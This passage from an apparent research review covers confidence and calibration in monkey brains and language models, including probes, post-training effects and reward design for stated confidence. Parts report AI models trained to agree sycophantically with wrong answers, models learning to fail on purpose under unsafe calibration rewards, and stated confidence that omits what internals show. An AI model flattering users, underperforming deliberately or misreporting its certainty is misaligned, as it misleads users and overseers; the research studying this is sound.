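Monkeys behaved similarly in an earlier experiment by Komura and colleagues (2013), *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*. The pulvinar is part of the thalamus, deep in the brain, and is closely connected to the visual cortex. The monkeys could judge a visual display for a full reward or opt out for a smaller one. According to the review *Cerebral hierarchies*, about 30% of pulvinar neurons fired more when the monkeys behaved as though they were sure, and weaker firing predicted opting out even when display quality was the same. Silencing these neurons with muscimol made the monkeys opt out more often but did not make their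 judgments less accurate.

The review takes this as evidence that the pulvinar encodes expected precision, the quantity that sets the weights in predictive processing. The intact accuracy is hard to reconcile with that reading, because a change in precision should change how the brain weighs the evidence. Lak and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may instead have opted out more because they were less attentive or less willing to take risks. *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* reports that silencing the pulvinar on one side of the brain made two monkeys less inclined to choose targets on the opposite side, but left their ability to tell colours apart largely unaffected. Another possibility, then, is that the pulvinar influences how monkeys select a target, whatever their confidence.

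The brain may still use uncertainty to compute choices. Lak and colleagues think it likely that the brain computes choice and confidence together in perceptual areas, then sends the confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex would then be like cutting the wire from a car's oxygen sensor to a dashboard warning light. The light goes out, but the engine still adjusts to the sensor's readings.

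If choice and confidence draw on the same evidence, interfering with the perceptual areas should affect both. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination and decision confidence, but only transiently* used light to suppress neurons in an area of the visual cortex that responds to motion. Two monkeys did much the same task as Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys. The suppression biased both their choices and their confidence, though the effect wore off. This fits a shared source of evidence, but it doesn't prove that uncertainty helped to make the choice, because weakening the evidence would affect both even if it didn't.

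### Tasks that depend on reliability

The animals in these experiments also needed little information about uncertainty to make their choice. As in the first-order model of confidence, a rat only needs to know whether its estimate is above or below 50%. Similarly, a language model that has already scored four exam answers only has to pick the one with the highest score.

A fairer test would vary each source's reliability from trial to trial, as in the example of the barking dog by day and at dusk. None of the experiments above did this.

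When a prompt contradicts what a language model learned in training, the model must rely either on the prompt or on its stored knowledge. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) ablated entropy neurons in this situation and found that models switched from one source to the other more often than when it ablated any of 100 random sets of neurons. Shrinking the logits wouldn't cause this, so entropy neurons probably do more than lower confidence.

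The result suggests that neurons involved in confidence can affect which source a model relies on. However, whether a switch helps or hurts performance depends on whether the abandoned source was right. The integral view specifically predicts that, if prompts varied in reliability, a model without its uncertainty would follow unreliable prompts too often and reliable ones too rarely.

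## Whether stated confidence reports the internal signal

Probes can predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. When the model outputs a confidence of 70%, that number may be based on the same information or on something else.

An overconfident model's stated confidence may follow the internal signal but on the wrong scale, like a speedometer that always reads 20% too high. Or it may have little connection to the signal, like a speedometer stuck at 60 mph. Recalibration would fix only the first fault. Stated confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as a probe does if only its scale is wrong, and much worse if it has little connection to the signal.

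### A forecaster with the wrong scale

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. The model reads a question and usually five news articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability. The researchers had it answer 302 questions ten times each and used probes to predict whether each answer would turn out right.

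The model was overconfident when it gave high probabilities. Answers it rated about 93% likely to be correct were right 70% of the time, and those it rated about 75% likely were right 44% of the time. The chosen probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

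But the probe was no better than the stated probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 versus 0.758). The stated probabilities were miscalibrated, but anyone with a record of past forecasts could correct them without looking inside the network, by reading "93%" as 70% and "75%" as 44%.

Stated confidence had a more serious fault in two general-purpose models, where its AUROC was lower than a probe's. On similar questions, GLM-4.5-Air's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.78 for the probe. The gap remained when Sarfati and colleagues excluded cases where the model had written a probability in its reasoning. GLM-4.7-Flash showed a similar gap, but it was no longer statistically significant after they excluded cases where the reasoning contained a draft answer. GLM-4.5-Air's stated confidence, at least, seems to omit useful information that the probe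 can detect.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested when the forecast forms. They gave a larger model from the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning section, so it had to answer at once. Its stated confidence hardly changed (the rank correlation across questions was 0.90). On 67% of the questions it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

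In the smaller model, probes at the end of the prompt already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. At that point the activations are the same for all ten attempts at a question, so these probes can only detect differences between questions. The model was right at least 86% of the time when the articles contained the answer, and about 30% when they didn't. Both the probe and the model may therefore separate right answers from wrong ones partly by whether the articles offer a good candidate.

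Another experiment gives better evidence that the stated probability follows the internal signal. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than five points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. They then compared the probe's estimates before and after these removals, and before and after adding a misleading article. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time overall, and 79% of the time when removing an article had changed the reasoning no more than chance would.

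The paper presents the probe as a lie detector for written reasoning. The result also shows that the model's stated probability and its internal signal respond to the same evidence, as we would expect if the stated probability reports the signal. But the articles could be affecting each one separately.

### Where the signal weakens

If a model's reports leave information out, that information must be lost somewhere between the activations and the words. Liang and colleagues measured how well classifiers could predict whether an answer was correct at four successive points: the updates that individual components add to the residual stream, the residual stream itself, the token probabilities, and the distribution over meanings, estimated by sampling 20 answers and grouping those that meant the same thing. The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

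| Point of measurement | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |
| Residual stream | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |

The network loses the most information when it converts the residual stream into token probabilities, but even that loss is small. On MMLU, where every answer is a single letter, it loses almost no information at any step. The residual stream adds the most information when the model is confidently wrong.

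Liang and colleagues did not include stated confidence in this comparison. In Kumaran's study of commitment, when models answered without reasoning first, their stated confidence predicted correctness markedly less well than token probabilities did. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more of the signal is lost when a model puts its confidence into words than at any earlier step. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because a model that answers once can't use the 20 other answers it might have given.

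### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the reason in the geometry of the model's activations. They had the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solve problems in one run and, in another, only rate how likely it was to solve them. One linear probe predicted how often the model got each problem right (R² = 0.55), and another predicted its stated confidence (R² = 0.85). The two probes used almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 means at right angles, 1 means identical).

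Two signals can be closely related even when their probes' directions are at right angles. If two numbers in the activations nearly always rise and fall together, and each probe reads one of them, the probes' predictions will nearly agree. Miao and Ungar checked for this by finding ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence. The highest correlation between the two sets in any layer was 0.40. After all ten accuracy directions were removed from the activations, the confidence probe kept at least 96% of its R².

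So this model's stated confidence is largely unrelated to the accuracy signal. But the geometry may result from the poor confidence ratings rather than cause them. If a model's ratings barely vary with its accuracy, a probe that predicts the ratings and one that predicts accuracy must use different information.

Miao and Ungar also report that the activations for confidence and accuracy were less aligned when they asked for a rating and a solution together. They took the difference between the average activations for high and low confidence, and did the same for accuracy. The two differences had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only gave a rating, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". But they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the prompt asked for the rating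 first. The reversal therefore can't be due to reasoning the model had already written, though the request for a solution may have affected it.

They then steered stated confidence directly. To build the steering vector, they compared high and low confidence ratings of the same question across 11 versions of the prompt, most of which told the model how cautious or confident to be. Comparing ratings of the same question cancels out its difficulty, so the vector mainly controls how confident the model sounds. At the strengths they report, it moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%.

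Finally, they used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer on each question, so that the model's stated confidence would roughly match the probe's prediction. Llama's calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037, and Mistral-7B's from 0.351 to 0.033. This is a practical way to correct the reports, and it fits the separable view because the model solved the problems in a separate run without steering. It doesn't show that the model can read its own accuracy signal, since the probe read the signal instead.

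### A circuit that raises confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the components that raise stated confidence in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Its method, *truth injection*, starts with a question the model got wrong. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", as though the model had said it, and compared the model's confidence in the two answers. They kept the cases where the model was much less confident in the correct answer, and traced which connections in the network accounted for the difference.

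A small circuit, containing fewer than 0.6% of the connections, was enough to reproduce most of the effect. Removing it eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones. The most important components were in the middle and late layers. For Qwen, eight of the top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other sets of questions.

The circuit doesn't detect whether an answer is true. Replacing Qwen's answer with a plausible wrong one ("priest") lowered the preference for high ratings by 7.7 points on the study's scale, an absurd one ("board game") lowered it by 8.7, and the correct one lowered it by 8.5. Qwen had chosen none of the three, which fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks commitment more than correctness. The circuit also shared only three of its top ten components with the circuit that retrieves the fact itself.

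The researchers then tried to correct the models' confidence in two ways. They replaced the activations of the top ten components with a fixed average, or they steered those components away from overconfidence at various strengths. These are the results for Llama on PopQA:

| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Fixed average | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
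| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

A model could achieve a calibration error of 0.018 by giving every answer the same low rating. If Llama gets about a fifth of these questions right, a constant forecast of 20% has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. The low error therefore doesn't show whether the corrected ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones, and the study doesn't report AUROC, which would measure this.

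There are two reasons to suspect that the steered ratings mostly didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Using a fixed average gives these components the same output for every question, which removes any differences between questions in their output. And as the steering gets stronger, the Brier score settles at about 0.16, as it would if the ratings were converging on a single number. The result at strength 0.5 is probably more useful. Its calibration error is higher, but its Brier score of 0.146 is better than the 0.16 that the best constant forecast would get at 20% accuracy, so the ratings must still have distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

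On MMLU, steering didn't bring Qwen even to that standard. Qwen got 62.5% of the questions right, so stating 62.5% confidence on every question would have given it a Brier score of 0.234 (lower is better). Its best score after steering was 0.263.

A model's numerical confidence rating can also fail to reflect uncertainty that its wording expresses. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Is it in the blue one? The model should be unsure, but it wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it completed a sentence ("It *is* in the blue box"), 27% of the time when it could say "I don't know", and 80% of the time when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

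Mazzaccara and colleagues found 20 internal features that push the model towards words like "might" and "could". Amplifying them corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know", but corrected only one of 241 numerical ratings. They chose the features for their effect on words, so a weaker effect on numbers isn't surprising. A rating of 5 is also ambiguous here, since the model could be certain that the clues don't settle the matter. Still, a model can have an internal signal of doubt that changes its words but barely affects its numerical confidence.

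### Noticing an error in the input

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether models detect errors in earlier steps of their work. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and inserted a wrong result, such as one too large by 1, as though the model had produced it. In each of five models and variants, a probe distinguished solutions with an inserted error from those without one with an AUROC above 0.98. The models that answered without extended reasoning never hedged. When asked for a confidence score, they gave almost only extreme values, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as those with low scores.

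Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing but not saying. However, the models' activations indicated that something was wrong in the prompt, not that the final answer would be wrong. The same probes did no better than chance at predicting whether an inserted error would spoil the final answer, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. This was a weak test, because the models solved less than a third of the problems even without inserted errors, so there were few right answers to spoil. When the corrupted step was regenerated, the probe flagged an error in 32% to 39% of cases instead of nearly all, but accuracy didn't improve to match.

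Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027), in *Unsure but Certain*, found the same mismatch in diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several rounds. They put spelling errors into school maths problems. In one model, LLaDA 8B, a probe detected the errors almost perfectly. The errors cut the model's accuracy from 56% to 37%, but its average token probability only from 0.988 to 0.982. Used as a confidence score, the probe was the best calibrated of the scores they compared, but it ranked answers barely better than chance.

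A probe trained on correctness, which read the activations at the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.575 for token probability. Yadav and colleagues studied token probabilities, not stated confidence, but the same requirement applies to both. Researchers have to establish that the probe has found an estimate of whether the answer is right before they conclude that a model's output conceals information it has internally.

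### Did the probe create the signal?

The readout fallacy applies to correctness as well as to posteriors, because a probe can predict correctness well even if the model itself contains no estimate of it. A meteorologist with years of weather records can turn a barometer's pressure reading into a well-calibrated 70% chance of rain, but the barometer contains no estimate of rain. Likewise, a probe trained on thousands of marked answers can learn which topics the model usually gets wrong, even if the model never learned to associate those topics with errors.

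The objection has most force against claims about calibration, because a probe trained on marked answers learns how often the model is right. Eternis-Forecaster's probe was trained this way, but Sarfati and colleagues scored the model's stated probabilities without first using marked answers to correct them. In their later test on maths problems, they used marked answers both to train the probe and to correct the stated confidence of a Qwen3-8B model that had been trained to state it. The corrected confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

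A probe's ability to discriminate is harder to dismiss, since it has to come from something in the activations. Sarfati and colleagues trained control probes on random labels and on shuffled activations, and these performed at about chance. That rules out a probe that merely fits noise, but the meteorologist would pass the same test. Some probes also work on unfamiliar material, which is a better reply. A probe trained on ordinary maths problems predicted an unmodified Qwen3-8B's success on competition problems with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.75 for token probabilities. However, the probe may partly be detecting difficulty, because the test combined problems from a harder and an easier competition.

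The most convincing evidence that probes detect more than which topics are hard for the model comes from holding the question fixed. When Sarfati and colleagues removed an article, the probe's estimate changed with the forecast even though the topic stayed the same. Yadav and colleagues found that a probe reached an AUROC of 0.65 using activations at the question alone and 0.72 when it also used activations at the answer, so part of what it detected depended on the model's answer.

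None of this shows that the model uses the signal when it states its confidence. Researchers could test this by steering a model along the direction that predicts correctness, keeping its answer fixed, and checking whether its stated confidence changes. Miao and Ungar instead steered along the direction for stated confidence. The line-break experiments on Gemma come closer to this test, because they showed that Gemma uses a stored signal when it reports its confidence. But Kumaran's later results suggest that such a signal largely reflects the model's tendency to keep its answer, so it may not be the signal that correctness probes detect.

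## What post-training does to uncertainty that the reward ignores

If uncertainty were inseparable from competence, training a model only to give better answers should leave its uncertainty intact. Post-training of language models tests this on a large scale. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then post-train it, often in several stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model imitates example answers. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and earns rewards, such as 1 point for each correct answer, regardless of how sure it was.

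### Calibration over meanings

Log loss rewards a base model for giving the next token its true probability. That doesn't obviously make the model calibrated about facts, since the same answer can begin with different tokens, as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" do. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration over the meanings of answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence in its most common answer.

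Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by arguing that miscalibration would leave an easy way to lower the loss unused. Suppose that when a model gives its most probable meaning 70%, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Scaling down the probabilities of all its wordings until they total 60% would lower the log loss by about 0.03 bits per question. The researchers proved that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, with only partial proof, that training finds such corrections when they are easy to learn.

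A correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict its own answer early. To make "Canberra" less likely however the answer is worded, the model has to adjust the probabilities of "It's" and "The" at the first token. It therefore needs to estimate, from the question alone, how likely it is to answer Canberra. The theory covers base models that give short or one-sentence answers, where this is usually feasible. It doesn't cover models trained on preferences or rewards, because they no longer minimise log loss. It also doesn't cover *chain of thought*, in which the model writes out its working first, because the model often can't predict the answer to a maths problem before doing the working.

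The results of more than 650 experiments, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly matched these predictions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered briefly or in a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version trained with DPO was badly calibrated, while the version with only supervised fine-tuning, which minimises log loss as pretraining does, did better.

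Chains of thought disrupted calibration in a different way. On school maths problems, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples disagreed with it. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism. They trained small add-ons for five base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers directly from a maths question. Calibration tended to be poor where the add-ons predicted badly, which was mostly when the model used a chain of thought. This supports the theory, but the theory requires only that a model can predict what it will say. So a model could be calibrated over meanings without separately estimating whether its answer is true.

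### Better answers, worse calibration

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report documented how reinforcement learning from human feedback affected the model's calibration. Developers have since mostly stopped publishing such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. Current measurements therefore come from open models.

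*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU. Post-training raised average accuracy from 68% to 72%, but raised average calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. Using the chat format added another 0.03. The Brier score also got worse, so the gain in accuracy didn't make up for the loss of calibration. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks commitment more than correctness.

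Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed one model, Llama-3.1-8B, through the stages of the open Tülu 3 recipe. They asked it 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if its average token probability was at least 95%.

| Stage completed | Confident wrong answers | Share of confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 92% |
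| DPO | 621 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 87% |

Confident errors rose almost fourteenfold, but much of the rise came from the model giving confident answers more often, whether right or wrong. The share of confident answers that were right fell less sharply. The counts also warrant some caution because the paper's tables for other models disagree about whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy.

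Supervised fine-tuning caused some of the miscalibration here, even though it uses log loss. Log loss calibrates a model to its training examples, which may not resemble trivia questions. But when *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods, supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left models overconfident.

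A reward for correct answers should produce overconfident token probabilities, as Wagner and Abend's coin example showed. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict in such training. But even if an answer's probability is no longer a good forecast, the network may still hold the information needed to make one.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found signs that some of this information survives. They trained a linear map from a post-trained model's last-layer activations to those of its base model, then passed the result through the base model's output layer to get a confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, this improved the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.150. Temperature scaling, which can only stretch or shrink the existing confidences, reached 0.202. They trained the map without marked answers,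 so it can't simply have learned which topics the model gets wrong. On TriviaQA, however, temperature scaling did slightly better than the map, which suggests that post-training had mostly distorted the scale of the confidences there.

### Training a model to agree

A reward for confidently endorsing false answers should do more harm. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. Each prompt suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question. The reward was 1 for agreeing, −1 for disagreeing and 0.2 for anything else, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely".

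Calibration barely changed, despite the paper's title. Calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions rose from 0.097 before training to 0.103 after, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance 38% of the time. The training may have been too weak to have much effect. Before training, Qwen corrected the suggested answer in two of the three prompts Sahoo sampled, so it gave few agreeable replies to reward. The training also penalised Qwen for departing from its original behaviour, which may have protected its calibration.

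### Why an anchor preserves odds

Researchers call this penalty a *KL anchor*, because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the original. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. Training then maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where β sets the strength of the anchor. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π. A small increase in π(y) changes the total at the rate

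R(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β

At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would raise the total. So log[π(y)/π₀(y)] must equal R(y)/β plus a constant, and for any two answers a and b,

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp([R(a) − R(b)]/β)

If the two answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their odds don't change, however weak the anchor is.

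Suppose the original model outputs "Canberra" 30% of the time, "It's Canberra" 10% and "Sydney" 60%. The reward is 1 for either correct wording and 0 for "Sydney". With β = 0.5, the best probabilities are 62%, 21% and 17%. With β = 0.1, they are 75%, 25% and almost zero. The odds between the correct wordings stay at 3 to 1 in both cases. Without an anchor, any split between them would get full reward, including 100% and 0%.

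The anchor doesn't preserve the odds between answers with different expected rewards, so it doesn't keep the answer calibrated. If a model's evidence supports Canberra at 70%, Sydney at 25% and Melbourne at 5%, and its original probabilities match, then each guess's expected reward equals its probability. With β = 0.1, the best policy outputs Canberra 99.6% of the time.

Actual training may also stop short of the optimum. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the usual penalty penalises a model for producing answers that were unlikely under the original model, but not for dropping answers the original would have given. In the example, dropping "It's Canberra" altogether would add only 0.29 to the divergence, which would lower the reward by about 0.01 at β = 0.04. A stronger penalty can hinder learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that β = 0.3 preserved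 a variety of correct solutions on one planning task. On a maths task, a small model trained with the same setting solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for a method that rehearsed solutions found earlier in training.

### Erased, rerouted or rescaled

In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks follow this theory and what happens to beliefs that the reward ignores. They first trained small transformers to predict sequences from hidden Markov models, so the correct belief states were known. In the main experiment, separate hidden processes controlled each token's class and variant. At certain points the network had to choose a token, and it earned a reward if the class was right. The variant did not affect the reward, although the network had learned to predict it.

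Li and colleagues then measured three things, each relative to the network before post-training:

- *Still represented*: how well a linear probe recovers the network's beliefs about the variant.
- *Still used*: how much the network's choices change when the researchers swap the input for one that supports the same beliefs about the class but different beliefs about the variant.
- *Share of variance*: how much of the variation in the activations comes from beliefs about the variant.

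If the first measure falls, the network has *erased* the information. If the first holds but the second falls, the network has *rerouted* its decisions around the information. If only the third falls, the network has *rescaled* the information. A smaller share of variance doesn't imply any loss, because dividing part of the activations by ten and multiplying the weights applied to it by ten leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

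The table separates beliefs that help predict the next token from those that help only with later tokens. A value of 1 means no change.

| Post-training | Represented: next token | Represented: later tokens only | Used | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Anchored, β = 0.04, and DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Reward without an anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
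| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Supervised, with prolonged weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

The clearest comparison is between two networks that earned almost the same reward, 0.691 and 0.693. The first, trained with a strong anchor, used its beliefs about the variant as much as before, even though they didn't affect the reward. The second, trained with supervised fine-tuning, used those beliefs only 15% as much as before, although its beliefs relevant to the next token were still 98% as decodable. The choice of variant in its example answers didn't depend on the sequence, so the network learned to ignore the sequence when choosing a variant.

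Without an anchor, the transformers settled on one variant for each class, whatever the sequence. Which variant they settled on usually depended on the pretrained network, but it matched that network's average preference in only five of nine cases. In the most common kind of reinforcement learning tested, this change began at a β somewhere between 0.003 and 0.02. Earlier recipes for language models used values such as 0.04 and 0.001, and Li and colleagues note that most current ones use no anchor.

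To erase beliefs, Li and colleagues had to apply strong *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless training counteracts it, for 50,000 steps instead of the usual 5,000. Even then, supervised fine-tuning erased only the beliefs that helped with neither the reward nor the next token. These were 69% as decodable after 10,000 steps, 30% after 30,000 and 0.1% after 50,000. An anchored network trained with the same weight decay kept 64%.

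However, beliefs can survive in a form that is hard to use. Li and colleagues froze the networks and trained a new output to report the variant. This took about 150 to 250 steps on the original networks and 230 to 430 after anchored training. After supervised fine-tuning, 2,000 steps weren't enough. So even when a probe finds uncertainty in a network, later training may not be able to use it easily.

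Li and colleagues also made the two hidden variables interact, so that the network needed its beliefs about the unrewarded one to infer the rewarded one. This comes closer to the kind of uncertainty the integral view describes. Suppose a token is 0 when two hidden bits match and 1 when they differ, and only the first bit earns a reward. A network that sees a 0 can infer the first bit only if it has some information about the second. In a more complex version of this problem, recurrent networks kept using their beliefs about the unrewarded variable to update their predictions under every kind of post-training, at 75% to 113% of the original level. Training for reward thus preserved the uncertainty that future answers depended on, as the integral view predicts, though it did not always preserve uncertainty that affected only the choice between equally good answers.

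### From small worlds to language models

Part of this pattern also appeared in language models. Li and colleagues gave three pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models long sequences from hidden Markov models. Probes recovered the belief states almost equally well from the base and post-trained models, with peak R² differing by at most 0.05 within each pair.

They also trained two Qwen base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to choose among six letters in three classes, again rewarding only the class. With an anchor, the odds between letters in the same class drifted from their original values and then returned, though this took thousands of steps with β = 0.04. Without an anchor, the models responded too strongly to the sequence, and the log-odds grew ten to twenty times larger. At ten times, odds of 3 to 1 become about 59,000 to 1. The small transformers had instead stopped responding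 to the sequence, and Li and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. They used artificial sequences, one-step decisions and a single model family, and they did not measure how large either effect is in post-training on ordinary tasks.

Li and colleagues didn't study hedging, but their results suggest what might happen to it. Suppose a grader gives "Canberra" and "Probably Canberra" the same reward. A base model might prefer the plain answer by 3 to 1 when its evidence is strong, and the hedged answer by 3 to 1 when its evidence is weak. A KL anchor should preserve both preferences. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that never hedge would teach the model to drop the hedge in both cases, though a probe might still tell the cases apart. With no anchor, the reward would do nothing to maintain the difference. The model might give the plain answer every time, as the small transformers would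 suggest, or it might hedge almost always when unsure and almost never when sure, as the Qwen results would suggest. In the latter case, the hedge would still indicate whether the model was unsure, but no longer how unsure it was.

The inference also assumes that the two answers earn the same reward. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models used in post-training often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct. If the plain answer earned 0.1 points more, training with an anchor of β = 0.04 would multiply the odds in favour of that answer by about 12. A model that had preferred "Probably Canberra" by 3 to 1 would then prefer "Canberra" by about 4 to 1, with no change in its evidence.

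## Rewarding the answer and the stated confidence together or apart

If rewarding answers alone distorts a model's confidence, developers can reward its stated confidence as well. Researchers have tried using a single reward for both, training the two separately, and leaving the model's words alone while reading its confidence with a probe. If a network uses uncertainty to reach its answers, a single reward might improve both the answers and the confidence. If it works out its confidence afterwards, a single reward could spoil the answers for no benefit, so either of the other methods would be safer.

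### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model assigns "Canberra" a 10% probability of being right, its expected score is 0.1 points for guessing "Canberra" and 0 for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, however low the model's confidence. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each reply from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score below a passable reply that contains made-up facts.

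Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, so a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9 points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above t, which is the same break-even rule as in the abstention experiments. Those experiments give some reason to state the threshold as well as the penalty, since models adjusted to an instructed threshold but mostly did not adjust to a penalty.

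This grading rewards a model for detecting whether its confidence is above t. To train it to state its confidence as a number, developers have to score that number.

### One reward for both

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point if the answer is right, minus the squared error of its confidence:

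- right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer: −q²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model earns the most, p² on average, by stating its true probability of being right. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns an average of 0.49, while stating 1.0 earns 0.40. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

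The squared error alone would not have this effect. A model that honestly states 70% would lose 0.21 points on average, while one that gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% would lose nothing. The point for a right answer removes this incentive, but only if the confidence term isn't too heavy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe. If the squared error has a weight of k, an honest model earns

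p − k × p(1 − p)

With k = 2, an answer that has a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12, so failing on purpose scores higher. The reward is safe only if k is 1 or less. Log loss is unsafe at any weight, because on hard enough questions the expected penalty exceeds the expected point for being right. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with unsafe rewards can learn to fail selectively on practical datasets.

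They also showed that the joint reward and the threshold grading belong to the same family. If a model faces the same question at every threshold from 0 to 1, stating 70% confidence amounts to answering whenever the threshold is below 70% and abstaining otherwise. When each threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), a right answer scores a total of 0.91 and a wrong one loses 0.49, exactly as in RLCR.

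### How well the joint reward worked

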